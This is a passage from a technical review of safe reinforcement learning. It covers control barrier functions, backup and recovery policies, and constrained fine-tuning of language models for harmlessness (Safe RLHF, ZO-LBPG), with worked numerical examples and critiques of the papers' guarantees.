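| PointPush | 0.6 / 18.2 | 0.7 / 14.1 | 1.0 / 25.3 | 4.5 / 20.2 |
| CarButton | 0.3 / 39.2 | 0.2 / 40.9 | 1.1 / 34.0 | 2.3 / 53.4 |

C3PO met the cost limit on six tasks. On HopperVelocity and PointPush, it had the highest return of any method within the limit. Its return on RacecarCircle was far above P3O's, which supports a gradual approach. P3O had higher returns than C3PO on three of the four running tasks, although Milosevic and colleagues report that C3PO consistently earned more reward than earlier penalty methods based on PPO. C3PO had higher returns on PointGoal and CarButton, but its costs were well over the limit.

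C3PO's policies were feasible in most training iterations. Several final policies left much of the allowed cost unused. On RacecarCircle, C3PO's final policy had a cost of 5, while C-TRPO's earned about 14 per cent more reward at a cost of 20. A barrier bias would produce this kind of shortfall, but C3PO's penalty has no such bias at convergence. Training may have ended before the policy could approach the limit, since each update could use only a twentieth of the remaining margin.

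C-TRPO's reported results changed between the two papers, while CPO's stayed the same. C-TRPO's final cost on PointGoal was 29.6 in the first paper, above the limit, and 23.3 in the second, below it. With five seeds per task, small differences between these methods are weak evidence that one is safer than another.

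## Control barrier functions and recovery policies: enforcement at every time step

The barriers in IPO, LB-SGD and C-TRPO depend on a policy's expected cost, so they can keep the average cost within its limit while individual episodes far exceed it. A control barrier function (CBF) depends instead on the physical state, such as a robot's position and speed, and restricts the actions available in that state. A safety filter enforces this restriction by checking each action the agent proposes and replacing any unacceptable action with the nearest acceptable one. Even an untrained policy is then safe if the barrier function and the predictions it relies on are correct.

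### A condition on each action

A CBF is a function h of the state that is zero or positive on a safe set and negative outside it. The filter accepts an action only if

h(s_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − κ) · h(s_t),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the trust-region cap of the same name). Each step may therefore use up at most a fraction κ of the current value of h. If h starts at h(s₀) ≥ 0, then after t steps it is at least (1 − κ)^t · h(s₀), which is never negative, so the state never leaves the safe set. Control theorists call such a set forward invariant. C3PO limits training updates in a similar way, but there the margin is in expected cost.

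Suppose a robot is at position 5, a wall is at position 10, and the agent chooses a new speed every second. The distance to the wall, h = 10 − position, is 5. With κ = 0.2, the distance after the next step must be at least 4. The agent proposes a speed of 3, which would leave a distance of only 2, so the filter reduces the speed to 1. If the agent keeps proposing 3, the robot moves as follows:

| Seconds | κ = 0.2 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 |
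|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 6 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 8.75 | 10 |
| 3 | 7.44 | 9.38 | 10 |
| 4 | 7.95 | 9.69 | 10 |

With κ = 1, the filter only requires the next state to be safe, and the robot stops exactly at the wall. With κ = 0, the robot cannot approach the wall. A small κ leaves more room for error but slows the task. To reach a target at position 9.5, the robot needs 11 seconds with κ = 0.2 and 2 seconds with κ = 1.

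The Lagrangian method uses constraint violations to adjust its penalty weight. The filter doesn't need any violations, but unlike the Lagrangian method, it has to predict the next state.

### RL-CBF: filtering with a partly known model

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, combine a safety filter with a rough model of the robot. They write the next state as

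s_{t+1} = f(s_t) + g(s_t) · a_t + u(s_t),

where an engineer supplies f and g, and u is everything the model gets wrong. Their algorithm, RL-CBF, estimates u from recorded transitions with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives both an estimate of a function and a standard deviation σ at every point. The filter then assumes that the error is as harmful as it can be within k standard deviations of the estimate.

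In the wall example, suppose the floor pushes the robot forward by an estimated 0.1 per second, with σ = 0.15 and k = 2. The filter has to allow for a push of 0.4, so the highest speed it accepts is 0.6 instead of 1. The filter becomes less cautious as more data improve the model, and when σ has fallen to 0.05, it accepts 0.8.

At every time step, RL-CBF solves a quadratic programme to find the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition and the robot's action limits. Quadratic programmes have a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and computers can solve small ones very quickly. Sometimes no action satisfies both the barrier condition and the action limits, so the programme allows a shortfall ε in the barrier condition, with a penalty of about 10¹² per unit to ensure that it is used only when necessary.

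If the shortfall ε never exceeds ε_max, the guarantee weakens to keeping the state within the larger set where h ≥ −ε_max/κ. With ε_max = 0.1, the robot could end up 0.5 past the wall if κ = 0.2, or 2 past it if κ = 0.05. A small κ makes the robot cautious inside the safe set, but it also lets the robot return more slowly once it is outside.

The theorem guarantees safety with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that the true model error lies outside the interval. At k = 2, the interval at any one state contains the true error with a probability of about 95 per cent. But a run visits many states, and the proof requires the interval to contain the true error at all of them. Adding the failure probabilities, as in the guarantee for LB-SGD, reduces the guaranteed probability to zero after 20 states. Errors at neighbouring states tend to be correlated, so the real probability is probably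 much higher, but the theorem does not establish that it is 95 per cent.

RL-CBF also changes what the agent learns from. With a simple filter, the learning algorithm keeps improving the policy that proposed a speed of 3, although the robot only moved at 1. Cheng and colleagues therefore add all earlier corrections to the next policy's proposals, so after a correction of −2, the next policy starts from a proposal of 1. Storing every earlier policy and solving every earlier programme again would be too slow, so a single neural network learns to approximate the sum of past corrections. Errors in this network do not affect safety, because the filter checks the final proposal, but they do invalidate the reward guarantee that RL-CBF would otherwise get from TRPO.

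Cheng and colleagues tested the filter with TRPO and with DDPG, another policy gradient algorithm. In one task, the agent had to balance a simulated pendulum upright and keep it within 1 radian of vertical. The filter used a model in which the pendulum's mass and length were both 40 per cent too large. With the filter, both algorithms kept the pendulum within that limit throughout training and quickly came close to the best possible reward. Without it, both exceeded the limit by a wide margin and learned more slowly and less reliably.

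In the other task, the agent controlled the fourth of five cars in a line and had to save fuel in heavy traffic. The filter enforced a gap of 2 metres, using a model that ignored drag and predicted the other drivers poorly. Neither filtered algorithm broke this limit, while almost all the unfiltered trials had collisions, even late in training. The filtered version of DDPG kept the required gap even though it never learned to drive efficiently.

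### Learning through the filter

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Emam, Notomista and colleagues, 2021) describes three weaknesses of RL-CBF. The method can solve its programme quickly only if h is a linear function of the state plus a constant, which restricts obstacles to shapes with flat sides. The network that imitates past corrections may be inaccurate, and the learning algorithm treats the filter as an unknown part of the environment.

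They avoid the restriction on h by working in continuous time. Their condition limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. For the dynamics they consider, dh/dt is linear in the action even if h is curved. For a round obstacle, h can be the squared distance to its centre minus the square of the smallest distance allowed. Suppose a robot is 3 units to the right of the centre and has to stay at least 1 away, so h = 8. With α(h) = 0.5h, h may fall by at most 4 per second. A speed v towards the obstacle reduces h by 6v per second, so v can be at most 0.67. If the agent proposes to move towards the obstacle at 2 and sideways at 1, the filter reduces the 2 to 0.67 and leaves the sideways speed alone. A computer still acts in discrete steps, so the condition protects the robot between updates only if the updates are frequent enough.

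Emam and colleagues also use Gaussian processes to handle model errors, with an interval for the error in each state variable. With three state variables, the intervals form a box with eight corners. The error affects dh/dt linearly, so the worst case is always at a corner, and the filter needs to check only those eight.

Their main change is to make the filter differentiable. The algorithm calculates how the filtered action changes with the proposed one and uses this to update the policy. In the example above, a slightly higher sideways speed passes through the filter unchanged, while a slightly higher speed towards the obstacle has no effect on the filtered action. The policy update therefore concentrates on the sideways speed. An algorithm without this information has to learn by trial and error which changes have no effect.

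Emam and colleagues compared their method with two versions that used a non-differentiable filter, one of which also had a network to imitate the filter's corrections. No version broke a safety limit in any run. When a wheeled robot had to steer past round obstacles, the differentiable filter alone was only slightly better than the alternatives. It helped much more in a car-following task like the one above, where the filter sometimes made the car brake or accelerate sharply. In that task, the version with a non-differentiable filter and no imitating network failed to learn a useful policy in several trials. In both tasks, the algorithm learned fastest when it could also practise on short simulated runs from its model.

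Another experiment showed that filters affect what an agent learns about its task. After training around one set of obstacles, agents faced 200 new layouts with the filter still on. The table gives the share of layouts in which they reached the goal:

| Training | Wheeled robot | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacles and no filter | 81% | 87% |
| Non-differentiable filter | 21% | 34% |
| Differentiable filter | 17% | 52% |
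| Differentiable filter, modular learning | 63% | 69% |

The agents trained with a filter had learned to expect low rewards near the old obstacles, even where the new layout was clear. The modular version reduces this effect by ignoring the filter's next correction when it estimates future reward. It then learns roughly how much reward to expect without obstacles and leaves avoiding them to the filter. The best results came from agents trained without any obstacles, which suggests that the filter was responsible for nearly all of the collision avoidance.

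### When no safe action exists

So far the robot could stop instantly. Suppose instead that it can slow down by at most 1 unit of speed per second. At position 8 with a speed of 3, it will be at 10.5 a second later even with full braking, so it hits the wall. The function h = 10 − position is still 2, which counts as safe even though the robot can no longer avoid the wall. The quadratic programme now has no solution without a shortfall. Allowing a shortfall lets the software keep running, but the robot still hits the wall.

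A valid CBF has to leave at least one acceptable action in every state of its safe set. Braking from speed v takes a distance of v²/2, so a better function is

h = 10 − position − v²/2.

At position 8 and speed 3, this gives −2.5, so the state is already unsafe. At position 5 and the same speed, it gives 0.5, and the robot can still stop at position 9.5.

The stopping distance is easy to calculate for a robot on a line, but not for a walking robot or a car on a wet bend. Cheng and colleagues call their need for a valid safe set a significant assumption and note that computing one is a lot of work. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, add that designers usually do not know the largest safe set in advance. Using a smaller safe set is still safe, but it may exclude states that the task requires.

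A strict filter can also keep an agent safe but leave it stuck. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists both this deadlock and infeasible programmes as open problems for strict filters. Deadlock can occur when the goal is directly behind an obstacle and the agent proposes to drive straight ahead. The filter removes the forward motion and adds nothing sideways, so the robot stops in front of the obstacle. The filter will not find a detour, though a learning agent may eventually propose one.

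### Backup controllers

A backup controller can be used to construct h without a formula. It is a simple rule, such as "brake as hard as possible", that an engineer has already shown to keep the system safe forever within some small region, called the backup set. A state outside the backup set is also safe if the backup controller can bring the system from that state into the set without breaking a limit on the way.

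The RLBUS algorithm, from *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Rabiee and Safari, 2023), checks this by simulating each backup controller from the current state for a fixed time. A controller's score is the lower of two values, the smallest safety margin during the run and how far inside the backup set the run ends. The value of h is the highest score. RLBUS uses smooth approximations of these minima and maxima because the filter needs derivatives. In the braking example, the smallest distance to the wall during the simulated run is 10 − position − v²/2, the function derived above.

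The simulation checks the safety margin only at sampled times, so the theorem requires a small reserve to cover the time between samples. The reserve is half the sampling interval times the state's maximum rate of change times the steepest slope of the safety margin. With samples every 0.1 seconds, a maximum rate of 3 and a slope of 1, the reserve is 0.15.

RLBUS combines a barrier with switching. When the system is well inside the safe set, RLBUS makes the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition. As h approaches its threshold, or as the condition becomes harder to satisfy within the action limits, RLBUS blends in more of the backup controllers' action. If h reaches the threshold or the condition can no longer be satisfied within those limits, a single backup controller takes over until the system is back inside the safe set.

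Hand-made backup controllers often give a small safe set, so RLBUS trains an additional backup controller by reinforcement learning, using the score of its own simulated runs as the reward. Because h is the best score among all the backup controllers, a good new controller adds states to the safe set, and even a poor one cannot make the system less safe. The new controller's mistakes during learning happen mostly in simulation, since the robot follows it only from states where the simulated run is safe.

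Rabiee and Safari tested RLBUS on a simulated pendulum with limits on its angle, speed and torque. The reward was highest at an angle of 0.8 radians, outside the safe set of the two hand-made controllers. Soft actor-critic without a filter broke the limits repeatedly. With the two hand-made controllers, it had no violations but could not reach the best angle. With RLBUS, it also had no violations, and after 100 episodes the safe set had grown to include the best angle and returns were higher.

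The claim of zero violations during training assumes that the dynamics are known exactly. The theorem has no term for noise or model error, so it does not cover a model that overstates the pendulum's mass by 40 per cent, as in the RL-CBF test. An engineer also has to supply the first backup controllers and prove that they work. This is a standard exercise for a pendulum, but there may be no accurate model of a robot that someone wants to train by trial and error.

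### Learning the barrier as well

*A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) presents PECTS, an algorithm that learns both the dynamics model and the barrier function h. Several neural networks learn the dynamics, each predicting a mean and a variance for the next state. Another network learns h from a safety sensor, which reports whether states near the robot are safe. Training pushes h to be positive at the safe states and negative at the unsafe ones, and to satisfy the barrier condition along the paths the robot has taken.

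At each time step, PECTS samples many sequences of future actions, simulates them, and rejects those that break the barrier condition. It carries out the first action of the best remaining sequence and then plans again. This approach, called model predictive control, lets the robot plan for an obstacle some way ahead instead of filtering a policy's actions one at a time.

The predictions are uncertain, so PECTS uses a cautious version of the condition:

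h(predicted mean) − L · (predicted spread) ≥ (1 − κ) · h(s).

The spread is the square root of the total predicted variance, and L is the fastest rate at which h can change with the state. The network's design guarantees L = 1. If h is now 0.4 and κ is 0.05, as in the experiments, the right side is 0.38. With a spread of 0.01, h at the predicted mean state must be at least 0.39.

If the model is wrong, the condition needs additional slack of L times the sum of the errors in the mean and the spread. When L is 1, errors of 0.02 and 0.01 require a slack of 0.03. This result is a guarantee only if the largest error at every step is known and the learned safe set lies entirely inside the real one. Neither is likely early in training, when PECTS often finds no acceptable sequence. After five failed attempts, it switches to a recovery mode that ignores reward and looks for actions that improve the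 barrier condition.

The condition constrains only the expected value of h, so noise can still take the robot out of the safe set even when the condition holds. Kaypak and colleagues derive a bound on the probability of this. In one car episode, an earlier bound stayed close to 1 throughout, which made it useless. The new bound was close to 0 when computed over 25 time steps, but it rose near obstacles when they extended it to 40 or 50. At 50 steps a second, 25 steps cover half a second of a 20-second episode. The calculation also used the true distribution of the noise, which a robot would not have.

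The tests used three simulated robots and two tasks, driving in a circle between walls and reaching a goal. For each method, five trained policies ran 200 episodes each. The entries give the average return in the circle task or the success rate in the goal task, followed by the share of episodes without a violation:

| Robot and task | PECTS | Planner with safety classifier | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
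|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, circle | 1195 / 100% | 1275 / 100% | 1234 / 97.9% | 528 / 94.7% |
| Unicycle, goal | 99.9% / 100% | 90.8% / 100% | 89.8% / 94.5% | 44.2% / 99.7% |
| Car, circle | 1154 / 100% | 1239 / 89.5% | 1262 / 94% | 266 / 100% |
| Car, goal | 98.0% / 100% | 77.4% / 100% | 3.4% / 84.8% | 0.3% / 99.5% |
| Double integrator, circle | 1107 / 100% | 1149 / 100% | 1270 / 100% | 289 / 99.9% |
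| Double integrator, goal | 100% / 100% | 99.5% / 100% | 99.3% / 86.4% | 100% / 98.4% |

The double integrator is a robot that controls its acceleration rather than its speed. PECTS was the only method with no violations on any task, and it trained for 500 episodes, compared with 5,000 for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. Those two methods limit an average cost, so occasional unsafe episodes are expected. The planner with a classifier is a closer comparison to PECTS because both use a learned model and the sensor. It subtracts 1,000 from a plan's score for entering a state classified as unsafe, and it had violations on only one task. The barrier therefore accounts for less of the gain than the last two columns suggest.

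PECTS's caution reduced its reward on the circle tasks. With the double integrator, the Lagrangian method achieved 15 per cent more reward than PECTS, and neither method violated a constraint. The absence of violations in 1,000 episodes does not prove that violations are impossible. If the episodes were independent, it would still be consistent with a violation rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

The safety sensor supplies much of the knowledge that an engineer would otherwise build into h. It labels states the robot has never visited, so the robot can learn about a wall without touching it. For the double integrator, the sensor also enlarges the robot's outline in proportion to the square of its speed towards an obstacle, which amounts to a stopping distance. Kaypak and colleagues acknowledge that relying on such complex sensors is a limitation.

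### Recovery RL: handing over control when risk is high

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a task policy only to maximize reward and a recovery policy only to avoid constraint violations, without using a barrier function. It can switch between the two policies at every action, whereas CRPO alternates between the same two aims from one training update to the next.

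A risk critic, a neural network, decides which policy acts. It estimates the discounted probability of a future violation after taking action a in state s:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[Q(s′, a′)],

where c is 1 if s violates a constraint and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. An episode ends at the first violation. If the estimate for the task policy's proposed action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead.

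The discount factor γ_risk and the threshold determine how early the recovery policy takes over. Suppose γ_risk is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.1. A collision that is certain to happen in 11 steps has a score of 0.8¹¹ = 0.086, so the task policy stays in control. At 10 steps the score is 0.107, and the recovery policy takes over. With γ_risk = 1, the score would be the probability of ever having a violation. The critic estimates the risk of using both policies together, so a better recovery policy lowers the estimate and lets the task policy act more often.

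Before training starts, the critic and the recovery policy learn from recorded examples of violations. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues produced these by steering the agent towards the nearest obstacle. The method therefore requires some violations, but they happen under supervision or in controlled conditions. In a task where a robot arm had to lift one block without toppling others, they used 20,000 recorded transitions, although 1,000 were enough for good performance. Without this preparation, performance was much worse.

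Recovery RL stores two versions of each step. Suppose the task policy proposes a speed of 3 and the recovery policy stops the robot instead. The critic and the recovery policy learn from the executed speed, 0. The task policy learns from a record that pairs its proposed speed, 3, with the result of stopping, so it can learn that proposing 3 in this state makes no progress. If the record contained the executed action, the task policy would learn nothing about its proposal and might repeat it indefinitely. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the block task.

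The Recovery RL paper compared its method with five other safe learning methods in six simulated environments, using ten random seeds. Four of the five used the same pretrained critic. The score was the number of successes divided by the number of violations during training, with 1 added to each. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. The other methods often had about as many successes but many more violations. One of them, SQRL, also used the critic to reject risky actions, but it trained a single policy on reward and risk together. Its lower score supports using separate policies for the two.

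In the block tasks, a recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned model of the dynamics did well, while a network trained directly to reduce the critic's estimate did much worse. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates for errors in the critic. They also tested the method on a physical surgical research robot, which had to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles, using only camera images. Over three runs, the method scored about three times as well as the next best one.

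None of this is safe exploration in the strict sense. Recovery RL had violations during training, and it has no formal guarantee when the critic is learned. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy could not avert it. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because the same warning could be used to call a human operator, though that would help only if it left the person enough time to respond.

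### What the agent learns behind a filter

An agent that trains behind a filter may have little incentive to learn safe behavior. In the wall example, proposals of 1 and 3 both move the robot at a speed of 1 and earn the same reward, so a policy update that differentiates through the filter gives the agent no incentive to prefer 1. Recovery RL's task policy learns from records in which a dangerous proposal usually leads to a rescue, but the same proposal could lead to a collision if the recovery policy were removed.

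RL-CBF is more promising in this respect because it adds past corrections to later proposals. In the pendulum test, the first policy relied on the filter to hold the pendulum at the edge of the safe region. By the last iteration, the filter made no corrections in the runs shown. But Cheng and colleagues report no test with the filter switched off. The task was also favourable because the reward was highest with the pendulum upright, far from both limits, so a policy trained on reward alone would also have learned to stay away from them. A harder test would place the highest reward at or beyond the edge of the safe region.

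Penalizing the agent for the size of each correction would make a proposal of 1 better than a proposal of 3. Someone would have to choose the penalty's weight, as in the Lagrangian method, but a bad choice would affect only performance as long as the filter works. Without some such incentive, the filter has to stay in place after training, and a faulty sensor or a wrong model can leave the agent relying on a policy that never learned to avoid the danger.

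## Fine-tuning a language model without leaving the safe region

A control barrier function needs a formula, a simulator or a sensor that separates safe states from unsafe ones. Nobody has such a formula for text, so people judge whether an answer is harmful, usually by giving a yes or no or a preference between two answers. Research on safe fine-tuning has therefore mostly gone back to limits on average cost, with the user's prompt as the state, the answer as the action, and the language model as the policy.

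### Safe RLHF: one score to raise and one to limit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three stages. The model first learns to imitate good example answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns scores that agree with their choices. Under the usual Bradley–Terry assumption, a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(R_A − R_B), where R is the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so an answer that scores one point higher has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Finally, an algorithm such as PPO trains the language model to score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage model.

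A single score combines helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. A complete answer to a request for help with a crime is helpful to the user and harmful to others, while a refusal is neither. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harm separately. The workers agreed on 69 per cent of helpfulness judgments and 67 per cent of harm judgments, compared with 62 per cent when they gave a single overall preference. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harm judgments. The cost model gives harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score.

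Their stated goal was to maximise helpfulness while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero. They considered this difficult for reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable constant to make the limit stricter. A Lagrange multiplier then sets the balance between the two scores. *Safe RLHF-V*, which extends the method to prompts with images, uses an update that *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) describes as similar to the original:

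ln λ ← ln λ + αλ · J_C,

where J_C is a moving average of the cost. The logarithm keeps λ positive, but it also makes a small λ slow to recover. For the same violation, λ grows about 100 times more slowly at 0.1 than at 1. The moving average adds to the usual delay of the multiplier.

Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Crowdworkers judged 53 per cent of its answers to the test prompts harmful before this training and 2.5 per cent after it. Each round also added newly labelled answers, and the last two added prompts that researchers had designed to provoke harm, so the multiplier explains only part of the improvement. A more direct test of the multiplier compared the method with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one score at the expense of the other, and moderate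 weights did worse than the adjusted multiplier. Dai and colleagues write that Meta's approach for Llama 2 required setting such weights by hand.

Developers of language models normally deploy the last iterate, but with plain primal-dual methods only the average of the iterates converges. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates this with an objective that is the product of a policy variable and a multiplier. With a step size of 0.1, each update moves the pair about 0.5 per cent further from the solution, so 1,000 updates multiply the distance by 145. The paper's optimistic updates make the last iterate converge, at least to the neighbourhood of the optimum, but they do not keep earlier iterates within the safety limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety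 Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has no formal safety guarantee for the trained model, and proposes a version that meets its constraint with high probability.

### Estimating a margin from yes and no

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* requires safe exploration because people may evaluate, inspect or even deploy any model that training produces. This requirement matters little when only another program reads the model's answers, but much more when the model learns from conversations with real users. The paper's algorithm, ZO-LBPG, adapts the log barrier of LB-SGD to human judgments. It doesn't use reward or cost models, because training can exploit their errors.

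The constraint is that average harmlessness must be at least b, so the margin is average harmlessness minus b. To estimate it, ZO-LBPG generates a batch of answers, and several people judge whether each one is acceptable. The method is based on the assumption that a person accepts an answer with harmlessness b + m with probability σ(m), so m can be estimated from the share of people who accept the answer. If 60 per cent accept it, m is estimated as ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and if 30 per cent do, as −0.85. The estimated margin is the average of m over all the answers.

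A unanimous yes would make m infinite, so ZO-LBPG replaces the curve with its tangent outside the range of values that m can take. For example, if m cannot exceed 5, a unanimous yes counts as about 6. Using the tangent also keeps the bias of each estimate small, in proportion to 1/M for M judges.

Adding more judges does not help if the assumed link between opinions and answers is wrong. Suppose people are slightly lenient and accept a borderline answer 57 per cent of the time. Every estimated margin is then about 0.3 too high, so a model 0.2 beyond the limit appears to be inside it.

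ZO-LBPG guards against random errors by subtracting a confidence width from each estimated margin. For example, if the estimated margin is 0.30 and the width is 0.12, it uses a margin of 0.18. With a barrier weight of 0.05, this raises the implied multiplier from 0.17 to 0.28, so uncertainty strengthens the push away from the limit.

### Gradients from slightly altered models

To find out which parameter changes make answers more helpful or more harmful, ZO-LBPG tries some. It moves the model's k trainable parameters a short distance z in a random direction v, lets the original and the altered model answer the same prompt, and asks people which answer is more helpful and which is more harmless. The preferences give an estimated difference D between the two scores, and each pair contributes

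(k/z) · D · v

to the gradient estimate. The final estimate is the average over many pairs.

Each pair has its own random direction. Earlier methods used one direction for all the pairs in an update, which gives the right gradient on average over many updates but can be far off in any single one. If the shared direction is at right angles to the true gradient, the estimate is close to zero however many people judge the answers, and it cannot be used to confirm that the next step is safe.

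The two models also share their random numbers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing a number between 0 and 1 to choose each token according to its probability. Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the altered model gives them 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19. With separate draws, the models would choose different tokens about 62 per cent of the time. With the same draw, they differ only if the number lies between 0.50 and 0.52 or between 0.80 and 0.81, which happens 3 per cent of the time. The two answers are then identical up to the first token where the alteration changes the choice, and most of the chance variation cancels, though disagreement among the judges remains. Reducing the noise matters because the formula multiplies whatever is left by k/z, which is 80 for eight parameters and a distance of 0.1.

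Like LB-SGD's trial points, the altered models must be feasible, because people read their answers. Suppose the margin is 0.05 and harmlessness changes by at most 0.5 per unit of parameter change. An alteration of size 0.2 could lower harmlessness by 0.1 and break the limit, while one of size 0.1 could lower it by at most 0.05, which would only reach the limit. The proof uses alterations small enough to use up at most half of the smallest margin that training can reach. Smaller alterations increase k/z and therefore the noise, so exploring safely near the limit takes more judgments.

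ZO-LBPG updates the model using LB-SGD's half-margin rule, applied to its own pessimistic margins. Under assumptions like those of LB-SGD, the safety guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − Tδ and covers both the iterates and the altered models.

The price is a very large number of judgments. Coming within ε of the best feasible reward takes on the order of

ε⁻⁸ + k⁵ε⁻⁷

of them. The paper emphasises that the leading term does not depend on k. But that term dominates only when ε is below 1/k⁵, which for eight parameters is 0.00003. At ε = 0.1 and ignoring constants, the first term is 100 million and the second about 330 billion. With the billions of parameters in a complete language model, the second term would be hopeless.

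### A small synthetic test

The first experiment used an artificial CMDP with six states, three actions and three harmlessness constraints, designed so that helpful actions tended to be less harmless. The best feasible policy had a reward of 5.31. Without constraints, the best policy had a reward of 5.88 but broke all three limits. Training began with a policy that chose actions at random, which was feasible and had a reward of 3.87. The baseline was a Lagrangian method that also learns from judgments and altered policies. Each method ran for 2,000 updates with ten seeds, once with 64 simulated judges per question and once with 8 judges and a quarter as many answers.

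| Method | Judges | Infeasible iterates | Worst margin, iterates | Worst margin, all policies run | Final reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | 64 | 0% | 0.081 | 0.052 | 0.58 |
| ZO-LBPG | 8 | 0% | 0.127 | 0.048 | 0.93 |
| Lagrangian | 64 | 66.6% | −0.118 | −0.192 | 0.08 |
| Lagrangian | 8 | 68.9% | −0.179 | −0.242 | 0.18 |

ZO-LBPG never broke a limit, but it achieved much less reward than the Lagrangian method. It closed 60 per cent of the initial gap of 1.44 with 64 judges and 35 per cent with 8, while the Lagrangian method closed 94 and 88 per cent. With noisier judgments, ZO-LBPG's iterates stayed further from the limits, as expected from its confidence widths. Doubling the number of pairs reduced its gap from 0.58 to 0.48, and removing the shared random numbers increased it to 0.65. Shared random numbers barely helped the Lagrangian method, and 64 per cent of its iterates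 were still infeasible, so its violations came mainly from oscillating multipliers rather than noisy gradients.

The experimenters tried four combinations of step sizes for the Lagrangian baseline and chose the one whose average margin in the second half of training was closest to zero. This criterion matches the method's theoretical guarantee but does not select for avoiding violations. Depending on the combination, between 33 and 83 per cent of iterates were infeasible. Tightening the limits for the Lagrangian method would have made the comparison more demanding. Its worst policy was 0.242 beyond a limit, so a buffer of about that size might have kept it feasible, possibly with less loss of reward than ZO-LBPG's.

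The theorem also does not guarantee the clean record observed for ZO-LBPG, because the experiment used δ = 0.05 for 2,000 updates, which makes 1 − Tδ negative. The step sizes depend on a curvature bound, which was set to five times the largest curvature measured in the runs. Someone who needed safety from the first update would have to know this bound before training.

### Eight parameters of a three-billion-parameter model

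The second experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open language model with about three billion parameters. Training kept these parameters fixed and changed only eight added numbers, which control how strongly the model's internal activity shifts in certain directions. These directions were computed before training from the differences between safe and unsafe answers, and between more and less helpful ones.

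The judges were simulated here as well. The reward and cost models from Safe RLHF scored each answer, the experimenters converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 5, and 256 simulated judges per question answered at random with the probabilities that ZO-LBPG assumes. The required average harmlessness was 2.25, and the initial margin was 0.89. Both methods ran for 300 updates with three seeds:

| Method | Infeasible iterates | Worst estimated margin | Helpfulness, last 100 updates | Helpfulness, feasible iterates only |
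|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | 0% | 0.025 | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| Lagrangian | 43.5% | −0.512 | 2.94 | 2.86 |
| No constraint (one seed) | 91.7% | −1.029 | 3.52 | – |

Helpfulness started at 2.39. ZO-LBPG raised it by 0.35 while its margin shrank to about 0.17, roughly one confidence width, and stayed there. The Lagrangian method raised helpfulness by 0.55. Even its feasible iterates were more helpful than ZO-LBPG's, so a developer who didn't mind violations during training could have picked one of them and had a better model.

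The difference in violations is large, but ZO-LBPG's count of zero is uncertain. Each margin is an estimate with a standard error of about 0.05, so the model with ZO-LBPG's lowest margin, 0.025, may have been slightly over the limit. Even allowing for this error, 31 per cent of the Lagrangian iterates were clearly infeasible. The altered models answered only one prompt each, so the experimenters could check only their average margin at each update. For ZO-LBPG, this average was never clearly negative, but a few of the altered models may have been infeasible.

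The experiment is also far from ordinary fine-tuning. It trains only eight parameters, but at these settings each update needs about 524,000 judgments and a run needs 157 million, more than any company could collect from people. The simulated judges follow the assumed formula exactly, so the experiment does not test the lenient judge described above. With three seeds and one baseline, it also does not show how ZO-LBPG compares with a well-tuned Lagrangian method or with LB-SGD trained on a cost model.

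The limit also applies only to an average. On the 0-to-5 scale, a model that scored 5 on 45 per cent of its answers and 0 on the other 55 per cent would average exactly 2.25.

### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem safety compensation. In its example, a model answers two prompts, and the answers have costs of −10 and 5. The average cost of −2.5 satisfies Safe RLHF's limit of zero, although the second answer is harmful. The Lagrangian method would even lower the multiplier.

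Charging only for violations does not solve the problem by itself. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty weight λ and maximise

J_R − λ · max(0, J_C − d).

Their method, CS-RLHF, ignores cost while the average is within the limit. Peng and colleagues also use a maximum with zero in their method, RePO, but they apply it to each answer before averaging:

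| Method | What it penalises | Value for costs of −10 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
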